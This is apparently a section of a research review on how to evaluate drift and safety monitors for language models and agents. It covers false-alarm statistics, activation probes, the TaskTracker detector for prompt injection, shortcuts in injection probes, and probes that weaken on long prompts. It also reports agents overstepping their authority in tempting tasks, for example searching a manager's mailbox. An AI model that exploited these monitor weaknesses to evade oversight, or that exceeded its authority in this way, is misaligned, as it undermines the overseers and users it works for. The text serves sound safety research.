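### Detectors tuned on one model

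Şenol used the summary version to test whether the detectors could find the scheduled changes once the collapse was out of the way. He developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models:

| Dialogues with an alarm | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy detector, changing dialogues (within 33 turns) | 6 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Coherence rule, changing dialogues | 11 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
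| Coherence rule, stationary dialogues | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The accuracy detector missed most of the changes even though it had the answer key. On Llama, the coherence rule raised an alarm in 61% of the changing dialogues and 50% of the stationary ones, a difference that could easily be chance with so few dialogues. On Gemma, the rates were 89% and 25%, so the rule was probably responding to the changes there, but it still raised false alarms in a quarter of the stationary dialogues.

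Şenol later built a detector that compares each turn with turns 1 to 30 of the same dialogue, which removed the wait until turn 40. He again set its thresholds on GPT-4o-mini. The detector identified 13 of 18 changes from accuracy in that model and 14 of 18 in Llama, but it also raised alarms in three of Llama's 12 stationary dialogues and in none of GPT-4o-mini's. From coherence, it detected only five changes in GPT-4o-mini, five in Llama and eight in Gemma. In Llama and Gemma, the coherence alarm usually came well after the accuracy alarm, so it would have been useless as a warning.

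### What twelve quiet dialogues can establish

No alarms in GPT-4o-mini's 12 stationary dialogues sounds reassuring. But if the true false-alarm rate is F per dialogue, the chance of seeing no alarms in 12 independent dialogues is (1 − F)^12. A rate of 5% would give a clean record 54% of the time. The largest rate that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

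F = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The same bound applied to the 12 safe training runs in Nghiem and colleagues' study: a monitor could raise a false alarm in more than one of every five cases and still have a 5% chance of a clean record. The formula gives the limit for other numbers of dialogues too, including the 59 and 299 from Gao's rule:

| Stationary dialogues, none with an alarm | Highest false-alarm rate still possible (95% confidence) |
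|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Gao ran into this limit with an activation monitor for web agents. The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for setting the threshold. These were too few to support even a 10% false-alarm limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

Using the same dialogues to choose the threshold can also make the false-alarm rate look too low. One alarm in 12 is already 8%, so a 5% limit requires a threshold above the highest score in all 12 stationary dialogues, which guarantees no false alarms among them. A thirteenth dialogue of the same kind has a 1 in 13 chance of scoring higher than the other 12, so if the threshold is just above their highest score, the expected false-alarm rate on new dialogues is about 8%.

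The three alarms in Llama's stationary dialogues are hard to interpret for the same reason. If both models had the same underlying false-alarm rate, all three alarms would fall among Llama's 12 dialogues about 11% of the time. The threshold may have transferred badly to Llama, or it may have been too sensitive from the beginning.

### How small a change can one dialogue reveal?

The length of a dialogue limits detection as well. Suppose that a monitor averages n independent answers, and that accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁. A single answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has a standard deviation of σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) before the change and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) after it. To detect the fall 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm at one check, the fall has to be at least

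(1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) / √n

With a starting accuracy of 80% and 20 turns, this comes to 24 percentage points. The scheduled changes in CDR-Stream lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, so many were too small to detect in one dialogue. Checking at every turn makes detection harder still, because the monitor then needs a stricter threshold to keep to the same overall limit. In Şenol's simulations, the detection rate within 33 turns of a single dialogue reached 80% only when accuracy fell by about 50 points.

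Pooling 18 dialogues at the same turn reduced the smallest detectable fall to about 10 points. A company could use pooled results to check whether its system tends to fail after turn 50, but they don't help an operator decide whether to interrupt a particular conversation.

An activation score is a continuous number and may carry more information per turn than a right or wrong answer, but the same reasoning applies. If the noise has the same standard deviation before and after the change, the smallest detectable shift is 2.49/√n standard deviations, or 0.56 with 20 turns. The smallest average ten-turn shift that Martorell and Bianchi found in their conversation probes was 0.33 standard deviations. Detecting a lasting shift of that size would require averaging about 57 independent turns, and a warning might then come too late.

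### Drift inserted into real data

Researchers who study data streams have long had this labelling problem. They monitor classifiers, such as one that predicts flight delays, for *concept drift*, a change in the incoming data or in how the inputs relate to the right answers. The moment of change is usually unknown in real data, so most tests use artificial data.

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) showed that a detector can score perfectly on artificial data and still raise false alarms on real data. ADWIN, a detector that monitors a classifier's error rate for changes, found every abrupt change in three balanced artificial datasets without a false alarm. On real flight data, where earlier research had located a change at the weekend, it flagged at least one of the two normal days in the test, and most other detectors flagged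 both. Two days is a very small sample, and ADWIN made no errors on real electricity data.

A compromise is to insert artificial changes into real data. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffle a real dataset, pick a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, and alter the records after it, for example by giving one class the label of another. For a gradual change that starts at s and lasts w records, the probability of altering record t rises in a straight line:

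p(t) = (t − s)/w

They tested 14 detectors on seven datasets, with 50 random repetitions for each dataset and kind of change. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones, which is discouraging because drift monitors are mainly meant to detect gradual change. The ranking also depended on what changed. One detector came first when the inputs were abruptly rearranged but close to last when only the labels changed, because it reads only the inputs. Similarly, an activation monitor that does well on one kind of inserted drift may miss another.

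Shuffling makes the "no drift" label believable in these tests because it breaks up any trend already in the data. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes the real order of events. Shuffling the turns of a conversation would make it incoherent, so evaluators of drift monitors have no equally simple way to guarantee a stable period before the change.

Another shortcut is to retrain the classifier at every alarm and judge the detector by the classifier's accuracy. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, tested this with a detector that raised alarms at random. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed changes but also with more false alarms, because unnecessary retraining can also improve accuracy. For some generators of artificial data, accuracy was almost unrelated to detection quality. Judging a drift monitor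 by the quality of the answers could mislead in the same way. The CDR-Stream results suggest that even random alarms would improve the answers if an operator replaced the transcript with a correct summary after each one.

The choice of scoring rules can also determine which detector ranks first. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) gives an example with three detectors and a score that rewards quick detection, few misses and long gaps between false alarms. On the same dataset, DDM ranked first with 29.6 when it monitored one type of classifier and last with 1.1 when it monitored another. The paper's own benchmark of ten detectors and 16 datasets fixes how long after a change an alarm still counts, and doesn't treat repeated alarms within that time as false.

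Iovine and colleagues conclude that evaluation is still an open problem and that adding more datasets won't solve it. They define "false alarm rate" as the share of alarms that are false, not counting repeats, while Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per unit of time. Neither figure is the share of normal episodes that contain an alarm.

### TaskTracker and inserted instructions

TaskTracker was an early activation monitor tested with inserted changes. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Get my drift?* to detect prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email that a model reads contains instructions from someone other than the user. They call the model's departure from the user's request *task drift*.

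TaskTracker reads the activation at the last token twice, first when the model has only the user's request and again when it also has the outside text, and subtracts one from the other:

Δ = a(request and text) − a(request)

A linear classifier then uses Δ to predict whether the text contained an instruction. To get labelled examples, the researchers inserted instructions at the beginning, middle or end of ordinary paragraphs. They trained the classifier on harmless instructions and tested it on others, including malicious requests and jailbreaks. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models at the best layers.

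The researchers knew where each instruction began, so they could also examine the timing. In Mixtral 8x7B, they measured a learned distance between the two readings as the model processed more of the text. On average, the distance rose when the inserted instruction started and kept growing afterward. They also wrote clean paragraphs that worked the same questions into natural prose, with phrases like "you may be wondering". At later layers of a small Phi-3 model, the classifier still distinguished these from inserted instructions with an AUROC of about 0.99, so it wasn't simply detecting questions.

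The label records whether an instruction was present, not whether the model adopted it. The researchers found about the same distances for instructions the models carried out as for those they ignored. This may be acceptable for security, since an operator would want to know about either, but a drift monitor has to distinguish the two. Each test also used only one request and one block of text, so nothing could build up over many turns.

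*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that later tested TaskTracker against people who knew how it worked. TaskTracker detected most of the emails that led the assistant to act, but its recall depended on which model's activations it read.

### Normal episodes that match in turn and length

TaskTracker compares each reading with an earlier one from the same conversation. Many injection probes use a single reading, which makes the choice of normal examples matter a great deal. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines a common test for agents that compares the moments just after an injection with other moments from the same attacked runs. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. A classifier that received only seven numbers about position and text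 length, and nothing from inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

They then compared each attacked moment with the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. In applications the probes had trained on, the median AUROC of standard probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At their default threshold, these probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments. Using a slightly different classifier and adding clean runs and harmless text formatted like an attack to the training data reduced this to 17%.

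A probe trained on CDR-Stream could learn a similar shortcut, because all the changes come at turns 34, 51, 67 or 68. It might learn to raise an alarm in the second half of a dialogue. Placing the changes at random turns would make this harder. Each dialogue with a change should also be paired with a stationary one that has the same messages up to that point and a similar length afterwards.

Length can make a monitor fail even if it has learned no such shortcut. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes below on short prompts, then tested them on short prompts and on very long ones that surrounded the request with large amounts of code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

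| How the probe combines its token scores | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

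The four probes look similar on short prompts, but on long ones the plain average misses almost everything because the harmless text dilutes the signal. If 200 tokens score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.2 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 0.0002 in one of 900,000. The maximum score gives more false alarms as prompts get longer, because every additional token is another chance of a high score.

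Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long benign prompts, but training took 22 times the resources. The probe that averages over ten tokens came close to this without any long training data, so how a monitor combines its scores can matter as much as the direction it measures.

These probes detect harmful requests rather than drift, but a drift monitor, like them, has to combine scores over a growing conversation. If it averages over the whole episode, it may miss a change that begins late. If it bases its alarm on the single most suspicious turn, false alarms will accumulate as the conversation goes on. Simulated conversations of 15 turns could easily hide both faults. To find them, evaluators need episodes as long as those in deployment, including many in which no drift occurs.

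## Test questions put to copies of real coding sessions

Some real coding sessions run to thousands of turns, but they have no labels. In May 2026, Ding and colleagues released ContextEcho, a benchmark that creates labels by putting test questions to copies of such sessions. The answers show a change in the model's manner, but there is good reason to doubt that the change is drift.

### Copy, question, score, discard

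ContextEcho contains 57 sessions, donated by 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI for their own work. The shortest has 28 user turns and the longest 2,484. The researchers measure a model at one point in a session as follows:

1. They copy the session's text up to that point.
2. They add a message that sets the coding aside and asks a fixed question, such as what the model's favourite programming language is.
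3. The model answers, and an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scores the answer from 0 to 3.
4. They discard the copy.

A score of 3 means the answer sounds fully like the usual assistant, for example because the model says it has no personal preferences. A score of 0 means the model commits to a personal view without hedging, for example by choosing Python because the feedback is instant. The judge sees only the question and the answer. The main results use five of the 25 questions, all about the model's experience of coding and of itself.

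If the researchers asked test questions in the live session, the model would read those questions and its answers at every later turn. After a dozen questions, the evaluator would be measuring a session made up partly of earlier tests. The questions would also interrupt an agent that has files open and tool calls unfinished.

Discarding the copy protects the session, but the question still affects the answer. Martorell and Bianchi also left their questions out of the conversation, and read their probes before and after each question. Asking a model to rate its happiness from 0 to 9 shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. Where ratings and probe scores were clearly positively associated, the probe explained 13.6% of the variance in the ratings when read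 after the question, but only 2.0% when read before it. ContextEcho doesn't ask for numerical ratings, so these figures may not carry over, but its questions also change the model's internal state before it answers.

### The drift gap

A long context might make a model answer oddly whatever it contains. Ding and colleagues therefore ask the same questions after *filler*, which is meaningless Latin-like text with the same number of characters and the same division into turns. The result is the drift gap:

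drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, so its drift gap is 0.83.

The comparison also removes part of the question's own effect. Let s be the score that the model's state would have earned before the question, d the change that the question causes, and f and r the filler and the real session. Then

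drift gap = (s_f − s_r) + (d_f − d_r)

The second term disappears only if the question has the same effect in both contexts. A question that moves the model towards the same state in both would make the gap too small.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. In controls run across the whole collection, the gap was 0.20 relative to filler and 0.68 relative to an empty context, so the filler alone must have lowered the scores by about 0.48. *SPASM* uses the simulated client's initial answers as its baseline, so it would count this effect of any long text as drift.

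### Early shifts in 17 of 23 models

For the main comparison, the researchers gave 23 models the same session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points. The average gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of them, although one of these, Kimi K2.6, was tested at a single point. A few examples show the range:

| Model | After filler | After the session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
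| Qwen 3 235B | 2.27 | 1.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Llama's score had plenty of room to fall but didn't. Opus 4.1 already scored low after filler, so its small gap is weaker evidence of stability. The gap varies just as widely among newer models. In September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

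The shift often came early. In a closer look at four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first message. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by the fifth message, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by the 25th. Opus 4.1 showed no clear shift in 1,500 messages. Across all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap did not rise steadily in any session and shrank slightly on average. It also barely changed when the agent software replaced older text with a summary, which happened 169 times.

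An evaluator looking for onset labels would get very little from these sessions, and even the early onsets are uncertain. For Sonnet 4.6 at the fifth message, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to 0.48, so the model could already have shifted by more than 0.30. That estimate used 25 answers per context. Narrowing the interval to ±0.15 would take roughly 215 answers per context, if the answers are independent. This is feasible because an evaluator can question copies of the session at the same point any number of times. Small samples can mislead badly. Haiku's gap at the first message was 0.60 in a pilot with five answers, but 0.24 with 25 answers.

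### How far the judges agree

As a check on the judge, GPT-5 scored 190 of the same answers, from 19 models. The two judges gave identical scores to 61.1% of them and came within one point on 93.7%. Cohen's κ corrects the rate of identical scores for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported κ of 0.42 implies that the two judges would agree on about 33% of answers by chance. Their scores had a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.75, and the average drift gap was 0.32 under both judges. Nearly four in ten answers would get a different score from the other judge, so the scores are much more useful for averages than for labelling a single answer.

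A larger check, in which five judges scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers from the whole collection, was less reassuring. Their average gaps ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so they disagreed on whether the model had become more or less like its usual self. All five found larger gaps in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Ding and colleagues rely on such comparisons rather than on the absolute level. An evaluator who needs to label a particular session as drifted or normal can't rely on comparisons between models.

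The researchers also measured six features of the answers without a judge: hedging phrases, expressive phrases, commitment to a named favourite, dashes, paragraph breaks and length. These features varied mainly along a line from answers that the judge scored as normal to those it scored as drifted. This is good evidence that the wording changed, but it isn't an independent definition of drift, because the features count much the same things that the rubric rewards or penalises, such as "I don't have" and "my favorite".

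On factual questions, such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero in 21 of 22 models, so the judge was not marking down every answer that followed a real session. However, it is hard to see how an answer to such a question could show drift.

### What the labels refer to

Ding and colleagues also replaced the real session with a shuffled version of it and, separately, with an unrelated session. The average score changed by less than 0.02 in both cases. Drift that builds up over an episode should depend on what happened and in what order, but neither had much effect on the score. A large drift gap seems to mean that the model has just been reading coding work, regardless of what happened in it.

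The main session came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other models received its messages as if they were their own earlier replies, so they may have continued in its style. Claude Code sessions produced about twice the gap of Codex CLI sessions in the same model, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two groups differ in other ways. As in Menon and colleagues' investment fund, an inherited transcript shows how a model responds to another model's behaviour. How far the 23 models drift in their own sessions is still untested.

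The practical effects were mixed. When told to output a single command with no introduction or formatting, the four Claude models often broke the rule after the real session. At one late point, Sonnet 4.6's replies were 13.8 times as long as its replies after filler. The models showed no such effect when the instruction specified the exact output, such as one word.

Models seemed to use tools better when they had the session's own recent text than when they had an unrelated GPT session of the same length. The researchers tested three models at 25 points in the session where the agent's actual next tool call was on record, and checked how well each model's call matched it. For Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was large when the recent text concerned the same task and close to zero when it didn't, so it probably came from knowing the task. But the main analysis left out points where a model produced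 no usable call, and when the researchers counted those as failures, the improvement was statistically significant in only one of the three models. An operator who cleared the context because of a large drift gap might stop some chatty replies but also remove information the agent needed.

Ding and colleagues claim only that the models' observable manner changes, and they don't assume a latent persona has shifted. Their labels are therefore behavioural proxies. They have an advantage over most proxies because an evaluator can collect them at any turn, as often as needed.

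### Using the answers to label an activation monitor

An evaluator could combine this procedure with a drift monitor using an open-weight model. The model would do the coding itself, so the transcript would be its own. At each chosen turn, the evaluator would record the monitor's score on the latest reply, then question copies of the session and average the answers. The copies would need the full context, because activations computed from an extract differ from those in the live session. ContextEcho mostly used extracts of about 30,000 characters, though longer ones gave similar answers.

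Much of the data already exists. Ding and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on all 57 sessions, and the model's weights and Assistant Axis are public. But according to scores from the judge they used for this model, it shifted in every session. An evaluator could therefore measure recall on these sessions but not the false-alarm rate, because none of them is normal. Using the filler as the normal case would make the test trivial, because the filler is Latin-like nonsense and a program that looked for English words could tell it from a coding session with an AUROC of 1.

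ContextEcho's remedy for drift offers a better comparison. It is an inserted exchange of about 78 tokens that reminds the model it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and shows it one correctly formatted answer. This raised the scores of nearly all models almost to the maximum, and it beat a placebo exchange with the same structure by 0.91 points. An evaluator could give the monitor the same session with the remedy and with the placebo, which would keep the code and the length nearly constant. But the reminder states what the rubric rewards, so the model may only be following an instruction, and a monitor could be right not to register that as a return to the model's normal state.

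One could also test whether sessions with larger gaps have more abnormal monitor scores. With 57 independent sessions, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.52. Since some donors gave several sessions, the true uncertainty would be larger.

If the monitor's scores agreed with the answers, the monitor could predict from a model's activations how the model would answer a question nobody had yet asked. This would be useful if the monitor did better than a classifier reading the session's text. But the agreement wouldn't show that the model was about to do anything harmful.

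Disagreement between the monitor and the judge's scores would be harder to interpret. The monitor might be wrong, the scores might be too noisy, or the question might have created the state behind the answer. The evaluator could test the last explanation by reading the monitor again after the question. If the monitor matched the answers only then, the labels would describe a state that the live session never had. The monitor and the answers may also measure different things. Coding is the obvious case, because Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near the Assistant end of their axis.

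A second label, for the session itself, would help. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) collected two kinds of label in 3,952 conversations in which a model played a student or worker, some with ADHD. At set points, the model completed a questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation, and three LLM judges rated its last three turns in the original. In a drift study, the judges' ratings would show whether a model that answers test questions strangely had also begun to behave strangely in its work.

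### Evidence from activations so far

No published study appears to have compared a drift monitor's alarms with answers from copied sessions. The closest test is in ContextEcho, where Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B recent text from the main session and steered it along the Assistant Axis at doses of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A dose of 1 was meant to cancel the difference in projection between the session text and an empty context. As the dose increased, the projection moved back towards the Assistant, but the judge's scores fell by 0.24 points. The correlation between the scores and the projection was −0.80.

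This is a reason not to treat a normal projection as proof of normal behaviour. The negative correlation is weak evidence, though. If it rests on one average per dose, a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. The experiment also tested only whether changing the projection changes the answers, not whether an unsteered model's projection predicts them. The researchers did not check whether steering had made the text less fluent, which could have affected the scores.

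*Social Priors* (2026) found something similar in fine-tuned models. Training on different descriptions of AI users moved all four versions away from the original model along the Assistant Axis. Capping this movement with Lu and colleagues' released settings did not change how strongly the models endorsed the claims they had learned. Capping did change the replies in Lu and colleagues' case studies, so the axis seems to influence some behaviours and not others. An evaluator therefore needs test questions about the behaviour the monitor is meant to warn of, such as recklessness or flattery, rather than about a favourite programming language.

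*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) linked activations to behaviour more closely. The study gave agents stored memories of a user's preferences from unrelated contexts, and these biased the agents' tool calls. It measured activations at the token that determined the biased setting, so it captured the internal change and the behaviour at the same moment. The memories moved the activations along the same direction as an explicit instruction to be biased, and steering along that direction changed the setting. Each case was a single prepared decision, so the study doesn't show whether a monitor could follow such a change through a session. But an evaluator could take the same measurement in a copied session by replacing the question about favourites with a decision that mattered.

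### Nautilus Compass and its synthetic prompts

Operators of closed models can't read activations. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a drift monitor for them that runs inside Claude Code and reads only the user's prompts. It compares each prompt with 25 sentences that describe good practice and 35 that describe known mistakes, such as assuming that a deployment worked without checking it. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good-practice sentences minus its average similarity to the three closest mistake sentences. The monitor raises an alarm if the score falls below −0.032 or if the prompt is very similar to any one mistake sentence.

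Since Compass never reads the model's replies, it can miss drift that doesn't show in what the user writes. The labels have the same limitation. Wang wrote 100 prompts, half acceptable and half inviting a mistake, and used them to set the thresholds. None of the prompts came from an episode in which a model was known to have drifted.

The reported accuracy is also too optimistic. The AUROC on the 100 prompts was 0.51 at first, and rewriting the comparison sentences to sound like user prompts raised it to 0.79. It reached 0.92 after Wang added sentences based on the prompts the monitor got wrong, so, as Wang acknowledges, the final figure doesn't estimate performance on new prompts. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for real prompts labelled by another model, but its evaluation section only describes that test and leaves the results for later publication.

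Real use revealed an error that the synthetic prompts had not. About 80% of the false alarms in Wang's own sessions came from automatic messages, such as task notifications, which the agent software delivers through the same channel as the user's prompts. A simple filter now skips these messages.

Even without such messages, false alarms would probably be frequent. At the best threshold, Compass classified 84% of the synthetic prompts correctly. If its error rate were the same for acceptable and unacceptable prompts, it would raise an alarm on 16% of acceptable prompts. The ContextEcho sessions average 214 user turns, so an ordinary one would produce about 34 false alarms.

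Compass also inserts a warning into the model's context when it raises an alarm, so the alarm changes the episode. Across six models, these warnings had no significant overall effect on behaviour, though they made the models somewhat better at resisting claims about agreements that had never been made. To test whether the alarms are right, an evaluator should record them without showing them to the model. The evaluator could measure the warning's effect separately by copying the session when an alarm is raised and giving the warning to only one of the two copies.

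## Failed agent runs as a stand-in for drift

Many agent tasks come with an automatic check of the result, which gives an evaluator a label for every run without test questions or a judge. For a coding agent, a program applies the finished patch and runs the project's tests. The label is objective and takes almost no extra work to produce once the run is done. Failures are also common. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 labelled runs by coding agents, which solved only 27% to 46% of their tasks with a limit of 75,000 tokens per run. Failure can serve as a stand-in for drift because an agent whose internal state drifts may well fail, but a monitor that predicts failure may not be detecting drift.

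### Failing without drifting, and drifting without failing

An agent can fail a task because it was never able to do it. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars and spreadsheets. In 65.0% of model-task pairs, all three runs failed. Most of these failures probably reflect a lack of ability that was present from the first turn. Capable agents also make mistakes. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent working without pressure never used an unapproved data source, but in some runs it put up to fifty clients' addresses in a field that all of them could see. The study scored this as an execution failure, separately from drift.

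Agents can also drift and still succeed. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 648 tasks that each have a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. An agent drafting a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for more details, for instance. A program checks every tool call against a list of violations. The published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply this breakdown of its runs:

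| | Overstepped | Stayed within its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 52.4% | 39.9% |
| Failed the task | 4.7% | 3.0% |

An evaluator who used failure as the label for overstepping would find only about 8% of the runs that overstepped (4.7 of 57.1). Failed runs were also barely more likely than average to have overstepped, at about 61% against 57%. The tasks were designed to tempt the agent, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Overstepping is also a behaviour, and it may be the model's normal way of working rather than a change in its internal state. But the example shows that failure can be almost useless as a label even for visible misconduct. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found that less serious departures are common in successful runs too, with at least one deviation or loop in 51% of 1,294 successful runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces.

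### Failure predicted from the first round

Even so, a monitor that could predict failure would be valuable, and there is evidence that activations contain the necessary information. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent must make an item by working through a series of recipes. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that matches a request. Each model attempted 100 TextCraft tasks eight times each and 200 WebShop tasks four times each, for 800 runs per environment.

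After each of the first six rounds, Ruan and colleagues applied a linear probe to the activation at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run would eventually fail. In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after a single round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, it rose from 0.591 at round 1 to 0.896 at round 3 for Qwen3-1.7B, but stayed near chance in the first two rounds for Llama. They then combined the probe's scores with a few features of the agent's behaviour to stop runs early. In the best case, this saved 60.2% of the generated tokens at a setting meant to stop at most 10% of the runs that would have succeeded.

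The probe also did better than a monitor that used only the behavioural features, such as the number of tokens, the model's confidence in them and the number of error messages. But that monitor had no access to the task, whereas the activations come from a context that includes it. The probe may have detected that a run was going wrong, or that the task was difficult. Ruan and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training data, so the probe could not have memorised which ones usually fail, but it could still have learned what difficult tasks have in common and applied this to new ones.

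### A predictor that knows only the task

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how much a predictor can achieve this way. They take two programming tasks from Django, a web framework, that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose that a predictor ignores the runs and gives each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Ten runs failed and ten succeeded, so there are 100 pairs of a failed run with a successful one:

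| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Correct (a tie counts half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC over all 20 runs is 90/100, or 0.90. Within either task it is exactly 0.50, because every run of the same task gets the same score. The predictor identifies the harder task but can't predict which attempts at a task will fail.

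The figure over all runs is the *pooled* AUROC, and the figure for pairs from the same task is the *within-task* AUROC. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

pooled = w × (within-task) + (1 − w) × (cross-task)

In the Django example w is 0.18. It is far smaller in a large collection, because each run forms pairs with thousands of runs of other tasks and only a few of its own. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed four collections. One comes from Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, who recorded up to ten runs per task by two open-weight models. "Mixed" in the table means that the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task:

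| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 34.8% and 40.6% |

More than 99.93% of the pairs in these collections compared runs that differed in task, model or both. With w at 0.0007, raising a monitor's within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.00035, if its cross-task ranking stayed the same. The pooled AUROC therefore measures almost entirely how well a monitor ranks runs that differ in task or model. In the SWE-agent collection, a predictor based only on each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, higher than any that Ruan and colleagues report for the first round. A monitor given the first five turns of each run had an AUROC of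 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within task.

### Hidden states compared within a task

To test activations in the same way, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the runs from *Latent Programming Horizons*, because the weights of both models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are public. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's turns and fed the exact recorded tokens back through the model. They then trained a linear probe to predict failure from the last token's activation at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. As in Ruan and colleagues' experiment, none of the test tasks appeared in the training data.

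The mean within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn for Qwen, at 0.551, was clearly above chance after correction for the number of tests. The method itself worked, since the probe reached 1.000 when given a feature that contained the answer, and the activations identified the software project almost perfectly. So the information about the individual run's outcome was missing or very weak in the activations. The Laguna data, with 142 mixed tasks, were enough to rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 but not one of 0.53.

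Monitors based on the agent's behaviour did no better early on, and scores across methods ranged from roughly 0.50 to 0.55. Three simple measures of the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at every turn tested, but scored 0.50 within task.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, using 256 attempts per problem by a 7-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations at the fourth token scored 0.849 pooled across problems and 0.496 within problems. Subtracting each problem's average activation before training the probe raised the within-problem score to 0.556 by the 32nd token. Three of the 22 problems produced most of this signal, and the model rarely failed those three. In two of them, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.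 A low average score can therefore hide a few kinds of failure that a monitor detects well.

Perhaps the early turns contain little to detect. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, measuring how closely each run's choice of tools matched the usual choice in successful runs by other models. Lee found no significant difference in the first half of the runs and only a small one 75% of the way through. After an unusual tool call, an agent's next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. If failures build up like this, a run that eventually fails may still have been normal at turn 5, and a monitor would be right not to raise an alarm there. The failure label applies to the whole run, so it can't show when the run started to go wrong.

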